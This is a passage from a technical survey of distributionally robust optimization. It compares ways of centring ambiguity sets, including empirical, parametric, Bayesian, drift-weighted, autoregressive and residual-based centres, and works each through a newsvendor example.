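where $L^*$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss at the best decision and $C_{\mathcal H}$ measures how rich a collection of loss functions the decisions can produce. Since a Wasserstein-1 ball adds the slope times the radius, this corresponds to a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$. The radius has to grow with $C_{\mathcal H}$, and the certified value may fall short of the true expected loss by an amount of order $1/N$.

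For a newsvendor with one product, $C_{\mathcal H}$ is small and the trade-off is favourable. For a portfolio whose loss is the fourth power of a shortfall, Iyengar and colleagues find that $C_{\mathcal H}$ grows with the fourth power of the number of assets. A decision-maker with few records and a complicated loss can then do badly under either analysis.

### The least conservative ball around the records

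Both analyses start from a Wasserstein ball and work out how large it must be. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) instead lets the decision-maker use any rule that turns a decision and the empirical distribution into a predicted cost, provided the prediction changes continuously with both. The rule need not come from an ambiguity set. The paper defines disappointment as the event that the true expected cost exceeds the prediction. If the rule is the sample average, the probability of disappointment for a fixed decision stays near one half however many records there are, because the average is as likely to be too low as too high.

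They require this probability to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rN}$, to first order in the exponent, whatever the true distribution is. Among the rules that satisfy this requirement, one gives the lowest prediction for every decision and every possible set of records:

$$\hat c_r(x,\hat P)=\max_{Q}\big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(x,Z)]:\;\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,Q)\le r\big\}.$$

This is DRO centred on the empirical distribution, with the likelihood divergence as the distance. An analogous theorem covers the decision that minimizes this prediction. The theorems assume independent records, finitely many possible outcomes, a compact set of decisions and a cost that varies continuously with the decision.

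The proof uses Sanov's theorem. If the true distribution is $Q$, the probability that $N$ records look like a given distribution $\hat P$ is roughly $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,Q)}$. The rule can disappoint only when the true distribution lies outside the ball, which happens with probability at most about $e^{-rN}$. If another rule predicts a lower cost for some decision and some $\hat P$, the ball around that $\hat P$ contains a distribution under which the true cost exceeds the lower prediction. A small adjustment puts this distribution's divergence strictly below $r$. If it were the true distribution, the probability of records resembling $\hat P$ would fall more slowly than $e^{-rN}$. The other rule would disappoint whenever such records occurred, so it breaks the requirement.

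The order of the arguments determines whether the ball allows outcomes that are missing from the data. Suppose $Q$ gives total probability $p$ to demands the shopkeeper has never recorded and scales down the rest in proportion. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,Q)=-\ln(1-p)$, so the ball contains $Q$ as long as $p\le1-e^{-r}$. At $r=0.03$ this allows unseen demands a probability of about 3%. The chance that an event of that probability does not occur in $N=100$ days is $e^{-rN}$, or about 5%. The ball therefore allows unseen demands only as much probability as the records could plausibly have missed. With the arguments reversed, as in the usual Kullback-Leibler ball, unseen demands must have probability zero.

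The prediction is "least conservative" only among those whose risk of disappointment falls exponentially as the records accumulate. Its radius $r$ stays fixed, so it never converges to the true cost. For small $r$, it exceeds the true cost by about $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of the cost, or about 1.4 a day for the order of 106.7 at $r=0.01$. A shopkeeper content with a constant 95% confidence can instead shrink the radius in proportion to $1/N$, as in Lam's result on likelihood balls.

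The bound for finite samples is also far weaker than the large-sample rate. With $d$ possible outcomes, Van Parys and colleagues prove that the probability of disappointment is at most $(N+1)^d e^{-rN}$. If demand can be any whole number from 60 to 140, then $d=81$, and with 100 records the bound guarantees 95% reliability only if the radius is at least about 3.8. A ball of that size includes distributions that put up to 98% of the probability on demands that don't appear in the records. With 10,000 records, a radius of 0.075 is enough.

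### Mixing the records with their worst case

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, keep the empirical centre and pull the ambiguity set towards it. They minimize

$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\ell(x,Z)]+\theta\max_{Q\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(x,Z)],\qquad 0\le\theta\le1,$$

which amounts to DRO over all mixtures $(1-\theta)\hat P+\theta Q$ with $Q$ in the original set $\mathcal P$. One would expect a larger $\theta$ to mean more caution, in the sense that the set of mixtures only ever gains members. They prove that this holds exactly when $\mathcal P$ is star-shaped around the empirical distribution, meaning that it contains the whole line from $\hat P$ to each of its members. A ball around the empirical distribution qualifies. If $\mathcal P$ contains only an expert's forecast, raising $\theta$ slides the centre from the records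 towards the forecast and adds no protection.

For any $\theta$ below 1, every mixture leaves some probability on the recorded values, so the set cannot contain a continuous true distribution. Tsang and Shehadeh judge the method partly by its bias instead. Across many four-day samples, the shopkeeper's minimized average loss has a mean of 10.3, while the best achievable expected loss is 12.7. Under mild assumptions, some $\theta$ removes this bias. With a Wasserstein-1 ball and unlimited demand, the bias disappears when $\theta r$ is about 0.8.

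She could not calculate that value without knowing the true distribution. It is also less useful than a certificate, because 12.7 is only a lower bound on the cost of any order, and the order she picks will usually cost more.

### A parametric model as the centre

The optimality theorem requires reliability under every distribution on the list of outcomes. Someone who knows that demand is at least roughly normal can use a weaker requirement, and Iyengar and colleagues study what she gains from it. They fit a parametric model, such as a normal distribution, and build the ball around the fitted distribution.

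Their central assumption is that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the distance from the true distribution to the fitted one is at most

$$\underbrace{b}_{\text{model bias}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{C_\Theta}{N}\Big)^{\alpha}\ln(1/\beta)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Here $C_\Theta$ measures the complexity of the model family, and the bias $b$ is zero if the family contains the true distribution. For normal distributions with a known covariance matrix and the Wasserstein-1 distance, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $C_\Theta$ is proportional to the number of uncertain quantities. Ignoring constants, the estimation error for ten quantities and 1,000 records is $\sqrt{10/1000}=0.1$, compared with $1000^{-1/10}=0.5$ for the empirical distribution. But with a bias of 0.2, the empirical distribution would become as accurate as the fitted model after about ten million records.

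If the radius covers bias and estimation error together, the regret is at most $2L^*r$. Without a ball, the bound uses the steepest slope over all decisions instead of the slope at the best one. This makes no difference to the shopkeeper, whose loss has a steepest slope of 3 for every order. It can matter a lot to an investor who may borrow heavily, because her worst portfolios are far more sensitive to returns than her best one.

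Enlarging the radius to cover the bias restores the guarantee but does not improve the decision. The shopkeeper who assumed a standard deviation of 10 when it was really 20 had a bias of 8.0. If she had known this and added 8.0 to her radius, her certified value after 100 days would have been about 42.5, above the true cost of 27.0. But with a Wasserstein-1 ball and no upper limit on demand, she would still have placed the same order. She also could not have learned the bias from the fitted model.

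Iyengar and colleagues tested the method on portfolios of stocks. They compared three centres, each with and without a ball, and chose the radius by cross-validation. The investor wants to reach a target return, and her loss is the square of any shortfall, so lower figures are better. She can short each asset by up to twice her capital. The returns come from the Fama-French data and follow no simple model.

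| Assets | Empirical, no ball | Empirical, ball | Beta, no ball | Beta, ball | Normal, no ball | Normal, ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 28.8 | 27.9 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 33.4 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 35.4 | 31.9 |
| 25 | 60.9 | 53.4 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 48.6 | 37.4 |
| 30 | 210.1 | 195.1 | 35.3 | 34.3 | 84.6 | 62.1 |

With 30 assets, adding a ball around the empirical centre lowers the loss by 7%, while replacing that centre with one made of Beta distributions (flexible distributions on a bounded range) lowers it by more than 80%. When the limit on short sales rises from two to ten times the investor's capital, the loss under the Beta centre does not change, but the loss under the empirical centre grows almost tenfold because the optimizer takes larger positions based on noise.

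The Beta model has one unknown parameter for each asset, so 30 in all. A normal distribution for the same assets has 495, counting means, variances and covariances. This difference is probably much of the reason the simpler model performs better, even though neither is correct.

The six-asset portfolio shows the opposite. It has enough records for the empirical centre, and without a ball the Beta centre has a 24% higher loss. Adding a ball lowers the Beta centre's loss only from 35.9 to 35.8, whereas it improves the normal centre with 30 assets by about 27%. A ball chosen by cross-validation can therefore reduce the extra loss from a wrong model, but in these data it helped least in the case where the Beta model performed worst.

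In a simulation where returns depend on observed market factors, a fitted linear model with an ambiguity ball had the lowest average loss in seven of eight settings, including settings where the model left out part of the true relationship. With a weak signal and a correct model, however, the published results for 50 and 100 observations are identical in every column. One row is probably a copying error, so the evidence is slightly weaker than the count suggests.

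A continuous centre also requires more computation. Iyengar and colleagues replace it with random draws from the fitted model, using 50 draws for each original record. For the χ²-divergence, a φ-divergence that squares the relative differences in probability, the number of draws that their theorem shows to be sufficient grows with the sixth power of the sample size when the model is correct. The good results with far fewer draws suggest that this number is well above what is necessary, but the experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions.

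### Bayesian centres

A modeller who centres the set on a fitted model uses the estimated parameters as if they were exact and relies on the radius to cover the estimation error. A Bayesian decision-maker instead puts a probability distribution over the parameters. Iyengar and colleagues credit Shapiro and colleagues (2021) with large-sample results for an approach of this kind, called Bayesian risk optimization.

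The shopkeeper's four days on record have an average demand of 100. If she knows that the standard deviation of demand is 10 and has no prior opinion about mean demand, her posterior distribution for the mean is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. Averaging the demand distribution over this posterior gives the predictive distribution, which is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 11.2.

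With the predictive distribution as the centre and a radius of zero, she orders 107.5 and certifies a cost of 14.2. With the fitted normal distribution, she orders 106.7 and certifies 12.7. Over many samples of four days, the two orders have almost the same true expected cost, about 14.2, and the Bayesian order is cheaper by only 0.04. The Bayesian centre mainly improves the predicted cost, which is now right on average. The prediction is still not a reliable bound, since the true cost stays below 14.2 in only about two samples out of three.

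To get a more reliable one, she can add a ball, and there are two ways of doing so. She can draw parameters from the posterior, find the worst case in a ball around each resulting distribution $P_\vartheta$, and average these worst cases. Or she can place one ball around the predictive distribution $\bar P$:

$$\mathbb E_{\vartheta}\Big[\max_{D(Q,P_\vartheta)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(x,Z)]\Big]\;\le\;\max_{D(Q,\bar P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(x,Z)].$$

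The inequality holds for the Wasserstein distance and for every φ-divergence. If the adversary picks one distribution within $r$ of each $P_\vartheta$, the average of the chosen distributions lies within $r$ of $\bar P$, so the single ball gives the adversary at least as many options.

Averaging the worst-case costs from separate balls around each model can give a much lower figure than taking the worst case over a single ball around the predictive distribution. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two models, one in which demand is always 100 and another in which it is always 120. An order of 100 costs 0 under the first model and 60 under the second. A Kullback-Leibler ball around a distribution with one certain outcome contains only that distribution, so averaging the worst cases gives 30 for any radius. A ball of radius 0.082 around the predictive distribution includes probabilities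 of 0.3 for demand of 100 and 0.7 for demand of 120, which give an expected cost of 42. Averaging the worst cases guards against errors in each model but takes the posterior weights as given, whereas the single ball also guards against errors in those weights.

For the newsvendor with unlimited demand and a Wasserstein-1 ball, the two methods agree exactly, because each worst case is the expected loss plus $3r$ and averaging does not change the $3r$.

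The posterior can also determine the shape and size of the set. Van Parys and colleagues describe a result by Gupta (2015), who looked for the smallest ambiguity sets that contain the true distribution with a required posterior probability as the sample grows. Balls in the likelihood divergence and in the Pearson divergence (also called the χ²-divergence) are both optimal in this sense when their radii are scaled properly.

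### Choosing the location of the set

The decision-maker need not centre the ambiguity set on her best estimate. If she wants a bound for one particular decision, centring the set on a distribution under which that decision has a high expected loss can have the same effect as using a large radius.

Suppose the supplier has already fixed the shopkeeper's order at 106.7, and she has the same four days on record. A ball of radius 9.8 around the fitted normal distribution contains the true distribution with 95% posterior probability and gives an upper bound of 42.1 on her expected cost. She could instead centre the set on a normal distribution with a mean of 108.9, about 1.8 posterior standard deviations above her estimate, and set the radius to zero. The bound is then 18.5, and the posterior probability that the true expected cost is no higher is also 95%. The second bound is much tighter at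 the same confidence, even though the only distribution in its set is almost certainly wrong.

The trick works only while the order stays fixed. If she could choose again, she would order about 115.6 against the new centre and certify a bound of 12.7, which would be false for every true mean except 108.9. When the decision depends on the location of the set, she has to check the bound for every decision the new location could lead to, which reduces the possible savings.

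### When the target is a different distribution

Suppose mean demand shifts to 106 again. For a parametric centre and the Wasserstein distance, Iyengar and colleagues show that their regret bound still holds if the radius covers the shift as well as the bias and the estimation error. For the shopkeeper with a correct model, this adds 6 to the radius. The calculation requires an upper limit on the size of the shift but no target data.

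Divergences can make the condition harder to meet. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Iyengar and colleagues multiply the estimation error by the largest ratio between the target's and the source's probability densities. For two normal distributions with different means and the same spread, this ratio grows without limit in one tail, so their result does not apply to the shopkeeper, even though the divergence between her two distributions is only 0.18.

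The optimality theorem of Van Parys and colleagues fails more abruptly. If demand stays between 60 and 140 and the radius is 0.01, the predicted cost of ordering 106.7 units settles a little above 14 as source records accumulate. The true cost on target days is 15.3, so the probability of disappointment, which should fall exponentially, approaches one. A Bayesian posterior based on the same records has the same problem, because it concentrates ever more tightly around a mean of 100.

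The experiments under shift are more encouraging. In simulated portfolio problems, the parametric centre with a ball did significantly better than every alternative. Iyengar and colleagues also predicted earnings from survey data, fitting the model to people over 25 and testing it on people under 25. Adding a ball improved the predictions considerably for both the empirical centre and a parametric centre (a mixture of normal distributions). Without the shift, the parametric centre did significantly better than the empirical one at every sample size, but under the shift its advantage was significant only with 200 training records. They set the radius using a small validation sample of people under 25, so both methods used some data from the target population.

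## Centres that give recent observations more weight

Suppose the shopkeeper's mean demand rose from 100 to 106 gradually, rather than all at once as before. It was 100 sixty days ago and has risen by 0.1 a day since, so the next day's demand, the target, has a mean of 106. Each of her sixty records now comes from a slightly different distribution, and none comes from the target. The average of all sixty has a standard error of only 1.3 units, but its expected value is 102.95, which is 3.05 too low. Using only the newest record reduces the bias to 0.1 but raises the standard error to 10.

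Forecasters usually favour recent observations in one of two ways, as Anderson and Keehan (2025) note in *Nonstationary Distribution Estimation via Wasserstein Probability Flows*. A rolling window keeps the most recent observations, weights them equally and drops the rest. Exponential smoothing keeps every observation but reduces its weight by a fixed percentage for each period further back. In ordinary forecasting, smoothing produces a single number, but the same weights can be applied to the whole empirical distribution to produce a centre for the ambiguity set. The newsvendor's order then becomes a weighted percentile.

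For example, suppose demands of 92, 97, 103 and 108 arrive in that order, and the shopkeeper gives them weights of 0, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45. The weighted 75th percentile is 108, but it would be 97 if the demands arrived in the opposite order. With equal weights, the order would not affect the percentile.

### The drift profile and the effective sample size

How fast the weights should fall depends on how fast the distribution moves. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2026), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, derive the weights from an explicit limit on that movement. Number the records backwards, so that $z_1$ is the newest and $z_N$ the oldest, and let $P_i$ be the distribution that generated $z_i$. The drift profile is a list of limits $d_1,\dots,d_N$ such that

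$$W_p(P_i,P_T)\le d_i\qquad\text{for every } i,$$

where $P_T$ is the target and $W_p$ is the type-$p$ Wasserstein distance. The simplest profile is linear, $d_i=\rho i$, and it holds whenever the distribution moves by at most $\rho$ from one period to the next. For the shopkeeper, $\rho=0.1$. A profile of the form $d_i=\rho i^{\eta}$, with $\eta$ below 1, suits drift that partly cancels itself out. A mean that follows a random walk, for instance, typically moves a distance proportional to $\sqrt i$ in $i$ steps. The profile limits only the size of the movement, so demand may rise, fall or change its shape.

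The centre gives record $z_i$ the probability $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. Two numbers then describe how good the centre is:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad \bar d_w=\Big(\sum_i w_i\,d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The first is the effective sample size, $N_{\mathrm{eff}} = 1/\sum_i w_i^2$. If every record has variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$, the same as a plain average of $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ records. $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals $N$ when the weights are equal and 1 when a single record has all the weight. The second is the weighted drift, which for $p=1$ is the weighted average of the limits $d_i$.

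### A bound that joins the two

For independent records with bounded outcomes, Keehan and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr\{W_p(\hat P_w,P_T)\ge r\}\;\le\;\exp\!\big(-c\,N_{\mathrm{eff}}\,(r-\bar d_w)^{2p}\big).$$

Here $\hat P_w$ is the weighted centre and $c$ depends on $p$ and the range of the outcomes. The bound applies once $r$ exceeds the weighted drift by a margin that shrinks as the effective sample size grows. The drift uses up part of the radius, leaving only the rest to cover sampling error.

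The proof first bounds the sampling error as if there were no drift. A weighted empirical distribution is a mixture of ordinary ones. For example, if three records have weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, newest first, the mixture is 60% the empirical distribution of all three, 30% that of the two newest and 10% that of the newest alone. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bounded the average distance between the empirical and true distributions for equal weights. Applying their bound to each part of the mixture gives the same rate of convergence, with $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ in place of $N$.

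The next step bounds the effect of drift by replacing each record with a draw from the target, paired with the original through an optimal transport plan. Record $i$ moves by at most $d_i$ on average (in the sense of the type-$p$ distance), so all the replacements together change the distance to the target by at most $\bar d_w$. The last step uses McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of many independent quantities, to turn this statement about averages into one about probabilities. Altering one record changes the $p$th power of the distance by at most $w_i$ times a constant, so the inequality limits the probability that the distance is far above its average. The bound depends on the squares of the weights, which is why the effective sample size appears in the exponent.

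The last step requires bounded outcomes, and Keehan and colleagues leave a fully general version open. Their bound also still suffers from the curse of dimensionality. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026), on neural networks that learn to offset financial risks, uses the same decomposition into ordinary empirical distributions to prove a similar result for the average distance.

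### Why the best weights form a triangle

For a given radius, the best weights make the exponent as large as possible, so they maximize $N_{\mathrm{eff}}(r-\bar d_w)^{2p}$. Spreading the weight over more records raises the effective sample size, but it also brings in older records and raises the weighted drift. The solution is

$$w_i=\max\{0,\;a_1-a_2\,d_i^{\,p}\},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants that depend on the radius and the profile. To see where this comes from, consider adding a little weight to record $i$. The sum of squared weights rises at a rate of $2w_i$, and the $p$th power of the weighted drift rises at a rate of $d_i^{\,p}$. At the optimum, the combined cost of the two must be the same for every record with positive weight, since otherwise moving weight between two records would improve the bound. A record with more drift must therefore have less weight, in exact proportion.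 Records whose weight would come out negative get zero.

For $p=1$, the weight of a record is proportional to $r-d_i$, so a record counts only while its possible drift $d_i$ is smaller than the radius $r$. With a linear profile, $d_i$ grows by $\rho$ each period, so the weights fall linearly with age and reach zero at age $r/\rho$. For $p=2$, the weights follow part of a parabola, which is nearly flat for recent records and steeper for old ones. As $p$ grows further, the weights approach those of a window, because a high power penalizes the largest movements most.

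Keehan and colleagues illustrate this with four observations, which from oldest to newest are 1, −1, 2 and 3. They take $p=2$, a drift of one third per period and a radius of 2.75. The best weights, in the same order, are about 0, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45. The effective sample size is

$$\frac{1}{0.2^2+0.35^2+0.45^2}\approx 2.7,$$

and since the three newest observations have drift limits of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the weighted drift is

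$$\sqrt{0.2\times1+0.35\times\tfrac49+0.45\times\tfrac19}\approx0.64.$$

This leaves about 2.11 of the radius for sampling error, and the quantity to maximize is $2.74\times2.11^4\approx55$. Equal weights on all four observations raise the effective sample size to 4, but their weighted drift is 0.91, which reduces the quantity to about 46. Putting all the weight on the newest observation gives 34. The weights that give 55 move the mean of the centre from 1.25 to 1.85. They depend on the ages of the observations but not on their values, so the oldest would have no weight even if it equalled the newest.

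### Windows, smoothing and triangles compared

The shopkeeper can compare all these schemes on her sixty days of records. To keep the arithmetic simple, we again assume she knows that demand is normal with standard deviation 10. Her centre is a normal distribution with the weighted average of her records as its mean, and the ball is of type 1. A ball of radius $\bar d_w+19.6/\sqrt{N_{\mathrm{eff}}}$ contains the target with a probability of at least 95%. For each scheme, the table uses the setting with the smallest radius.

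| Weights | Average age in days | Effective sample size | Radius | Certified value | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, all 60 days | 30.5 | 60 | 5.6 | 29.5 | 13.5 |
| Window of 34 days | 17.5 | 34 | 5.1 | 28.0 | 13.1 |
| Smoothing, 4.2% a day | 18.9 | 40 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 13.1 |
| Triangular, 48 days | 16.7 | 36 | 4.9 | 27.5 | 13.1 |

The triangular weights reach zero at 49 days, which matches the theoretical cut-off $r/\rho$ for a radius $r$ of 4.9 and a drift $\rho$ of 0.1. Keehan and colleagues find that the best window length is about two thirds of $r/\rho$, which here is 34 days.

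Most of the improvement comes from discounting old records at all. Her orders cost practically the same under the three discounting schemes, and the triangle does better only on the certified value. If demand drifted by 0.01 a day instead of 0.1, even discounting would hardly matter, because the best window would be about 157 days long and she would keep all sixty records.

When the record is long and the drift is slow, the schemes are easy to rank by the exponent in the bound. The percentages below compare each scheme, at its best setting, with the optimal weights, which are set at 100%. They follow from the formulas above for a linear profile.

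| Weights | $p=1$ | $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 100% | 98.6% |
| Window | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Exponential smoothing | 88.9% | 75.9% |

If the optimal weights limit the probability of missing the target to 5%, a window with 88.9% of their exponent limits it to about 7%, and smoothing with 75.9% limits it to about 10%. Smoothing does badly for $p=2$ because it never fully drops the oldest records, and squaring makes their large drift count for more. It does better in the shopkeeper's table partly because her records end after sixty days, so there are no older ones to weight. Keehan and colleagues recommend triangular weights as a rule of thumb, even where they are not exactly optimal.

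Once the shopkeeper has 48 days of records, a longer history doesn't help. Older records fall outside the triangle, and the radius stays at 4.9 for as long as the drift continues. In the theory, when there are few uncertain quantities, the smallest radius grows roughly as the cube root of the drift per period over a wide range. Her figures are consistent with this, since a drift eight times as fast only about doubles her radius. When the drift is very fast, all the weight goes to the newest record and the radius grows in proportion to the drift.

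### Why one ball per observation fails

A decision-maker could also avoid choosing weights by drawing a separate ball around each observation, with a larger radius for older ones, and protecting against every distribution that lies in all of the balls. This adapts a method from *Wasserstein DRO with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) by treating each period of drifting data as a separate source. The paper's sources usually supply many observations each, whereas each period supplies only one.

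Keehan and colleagues object first that the resulting set does not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose there is no drift and demand is 100 every day. Every ball is then centred on the same point, and even after ten thousand days the set is still a ball of positive size around 100. This is because each ball's radius must allow for the error of a single observation, and that allowance does not fall as more days come in. If anything, it rises, because the decision-maker has to divide the permitted probability of error among more balls.

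The second objection concerns high dimensions. Let the target be uniform on a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions, and let $\xi$ be any observation from it. The squared type-2 distance from the point mass at $\xi$ to the target is

$$\|\xi\|^2+\frac{m}{m+2},$$

while the squared distance to the point mass at the origin is only $\|\xi\|^2$. Any ball around $\xi$ that contains the target therefore also contains the distribution in which the outcome is certain to be zero, and so does the intersection of all such balls. That distribution lies at a distance of $\sqrt{m/(m+2)}$ from the target. In ten dimensions this is 0.91, and it approaches 1, the radius of the whole domain, as $m$ grows.

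The shopkeeper, who has only one product, has a milder form of the same problem. Even if a recorded demand is exactly 106, the type-1 distance from that point to her target distribution is 8.0, so none of her sixty balls can contain the target with a smaller radius. A radius of 4.9 is enough around the triangular centre. Any intersection of the sixty balls that contains the target also contains the distribution in which demand is certain to be 106.

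### The newsvendor experiments

Keehan and colleagues test the weighted centre on a newsvendor problem in which demand changes randomly over time. In an earlier version of the paper, the newsvendor sells one item to 1,000 potential customers, with a cost of 4 for each missed sale and 1 for each unsold unit. At the start, each customer buys with probability 0.1 on nine days out of ten and with probability 0.5 on the tenth. The two probabilities then follow separate random walks, with steps of at most $\delta$ per period. The newsvendor has 100 past demands. She tests different parameters on thirty orders within that history, then uses those with the lowest total cost to place a final order. The results are averages over 1,000 such simulations. The November 2026 version extends the experiment to up to ten items.

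The weighted method uses a type-2 ball. In the newsvendor problem, both the ball's radius and the drift per period are tuned. The method is compared with equal weighting (sample average approximation), exponential smoothing without a ball, and a method that uses one ball per observation.

Equal weighting has the lowest cost for a single item when the drift is very slow. The weighted method can reproduce equal weighting with the right parameters, but tuning does not always find them, so its cost is slightly higher. When the drift is moderate or faster, equal weighting performs poorly and the weighted method has the lowest cost. With ten items, its advantage over smoothing reaches about 11% at $\delta=0.05$ and about 15% at $\delta=0.1$. It also outperforms the method that uses one ball per observation, whose relative performance worsens sharply when a few more items are added. Replacing the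 optimal weights with triangular ones makes no difference beyond the standard error.

The weighted method differs from smoothing both in the shape of its weights and in having a ball. Keehan and colleagues attribute much of the gain under strong drift to distributional robustness. Testing smoothed weights with a tuned ball around them would show how much the shape of the weights contributes, but the competitors include neither that combination nor a window. Judging by the small differences between schemes in the shopkeeper's table, the ball may well account for most of the 15%. The advantage grows with the number of items, but so does the total drift for a given $\delta$, because each item's probability moves separately.

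### When nobody knows the drift

The theory requires the drift profile to be known, which is a strong assumption. If the shopkeeper builds her triangular centre for a drift of 0.1 a day and the true drift is 0.2, the probability that her ball contains the target falls from over 95% to about 83%. Keehan and colleagues say the assumption is not restrictive in practice, because a decision-maker can tune the profile's parameters by choosing those that would have led to the lowest costs in the past. They did this in their experiments, where demand follows a random walk and the newsvendor never learns $\delta$.

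This answers the objection for decisions, but it does not restore the certificate. The best weights depend only on the ratio $r/\rho$. With a type-1 ball and unlimited demand, the radius affects the shopkeeper's order only through these weights, so a radius of 5 with a drift of 0.1 leads to the same order every day as a radius of 10 with a drift of 0.2. The two settings therefore have the same past costs, and tuning on those costs cannot separate them, but their certified values are about 27.7 and 42.7. A type-2 ball avoids this problem because its radius also affects the order directly. Even then, tuning selects the radius with the lowest cost, and the ball of that radius need not contain the target with any particular probability.

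A method can do nearly as well without knowing the drift as with it. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give a procedure for classification and regression whose error is almost that of an algorithm given the size of the drift in advance. *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions* (2023) starts with a fixed window for a newsvendor who knows how much demand varies, then builds on it a method that achieves the same regret bound when she does not. These results concern prediction error and regret, and neither paper provides an ambiguity set. Mazzetto and Upfal also target the distribution behind the latest observation, whereas the shopkeeper needs the distribution behind the next one. She can learn something about past drift from her records, but she must still assume a limit on how much the distribution changes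 between the last record and tomorrow.

Anderson and Keehan let the data determine the weights more directly. They estimate a whole sequence of distributions $Q_1,\dots,Q_N$, here numbered from oldest to newest along with the records, by maximizing

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln Q_t(z_t)-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}W_1(Q_t,Q_{t+1}).$$

The first sum rewards distributions that make the observations likely, and the second penalizes change from one period to the next. When $\lambda$ is infinite, every $Q_t$ is the ordinary empirical distribution, and when it is zero, each $Q_t$ puts all its probability on that period's record. For values of $\lambda$ in between, the last distribution puts probability only on recorded values, and never more on an older record than on a newer one. Unlike triangular weights, these weights depend on the records' values as well as their ages, because moving probability to a more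 distant value incurs a larger penalty. The decision-maker still has to choose $\lambda$.

### Centres predicted by a time-series model

A weighted average of past records always lags behind a steady trend. A model of how demand changes can remove the lag by predicting where the distribution will be next. Dou and Anitescu (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Correlated Data from Vector Autoregressive Processes*, assume that each observation is a fixed linear function of the previous one plus independent noise:

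$$y_{t+1}=Ay_t+\xi_t.$$

One method estimates the matrix $A$ by regression, applies it to the latest observation and adds each past prediction error to the result, which gives an empirical distribution for the next outcome. It uses one radius for errors in $A$ and another for errors in the noise distribution. In simulated portfolio problems, this method had higher median regret than trusting the fitted model's prediction outright, but lower regret in bad cases. With five assets, eight observations and the lower noise level, its median regret was 0.59 compared with 0.49, and its 90th percentile was 0.92 compared with 1.27.

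On nine technology stocks from 2013 to 2018, modelling the dynamics improved returns very little. The average daily return was 0.822 on the paper's scale with the model of the dynamics and 0.819 with a version of DRO that treats the observations as independent. At the 10th percentile, the returns were −9.76 and −9.89, respectively. Daily stock returns are hard to predict from the previous day's, so this is a difficult test for an autoregressive centre.

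Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data*, study outcomes that move between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Their centre is the observed frequency of each transition between states. They place a ball around it, using a version of the likelihood divergence adapted to such transitions, and this extends the optimality result of Van Parys and colleagues to dependent data. The method assumes that the transition probabilities never change and targets the long-run distribution of the states, so it suits a shopkeeper whose busy days come in clusters, but not one whose customers are gradually buying more. Keehan and colleagues instead allow almost any gradual change but require the records to be independent given the distributions.

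The shopkeeper's simplest predicted centre comes from fitting a straight line through her records and extending it by a day. With sixty days of records, this centre needs a radius of 5.1 for 95% confidence, slightly more than the triangular weights need. But she does not have to know the slope, and the radius keeps shrinking as her records grow. After 240 days of steady growth, it is 2.5, while the triangular centre still needs 4.9.

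Now suppose that growth turned into an equally fast decline twenty days ago. The line is fitted mostly to the 220 days of growth, so the mean it predicts is on average 3.4 units too high, and its ball contains the target with probability of only about 26%. The triangular ball still contains the target with probability at least 95%, because demand has never moved by more than 0.1 a day in either direction.

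## Centres corrected with held-out outcomes

The straight line predicts tomorrow's distribution from the date, and the autoregressive model predicts it from yesterday's outcome. Other information, which DRO papers call the context, can also be used for prediction. If rain keeps customers at home, the shopkeeper should order less when rain is likely, and her centre should describe demand on wet days rather than on all days. The target is then the distribution of demand given tomorrow's context.

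Suppose half of all days are wet, and mean demand is 106 on dry days and 90 on wet ones. The shopkeeper has bought a forecasting model that gets both means right. As new outcomes come in, she can keep using the model unchanged, refit it, or correct its output without refitting it.

### A forecast plus its past errors

Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, write demand as $Z=f(s)+\varepsilon$, where $s$ is the context, $f(s)$ is mean demand in that context and $\varepsilon$ is an error with mean zero. They estimate $f$ by regression on $n$ past days and then add every past error to the forecast for the new context:

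$$\hat P_s=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_{\hat f(s)+\hat\varepsilon_i},\qquad \hat\varepsilon_i=z_i-\hat f(s_i),$$

where $\delta_z$ is the distribution that gives $z$ probability 1. (If a sum falls outside the possible range, such as a negative demand, they move it to the nearest possible value.)

Say the shopkeeper's forecasts missed by −8, −3, 3 and 8 on four past days, some wet and some dry. For a dry day, her centre gives probability 0.25 to each of 98, 103, 109 and 114. For a wet day, the four values are 82, 87, 93 and 98. Every past day contributes to both centres, which helps if she has few records of wet days.

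This centre differs from the target because of three errors: the forecast error in the new context, the distortion of the residuals by errors in the fitted means on past days, and sampling error. Kannan and colleagues choose a radius that covers all three and gives a valid certificate. With ordinary linear regression, the first two errors shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, but the third is still subject to the curse of dimensionality.

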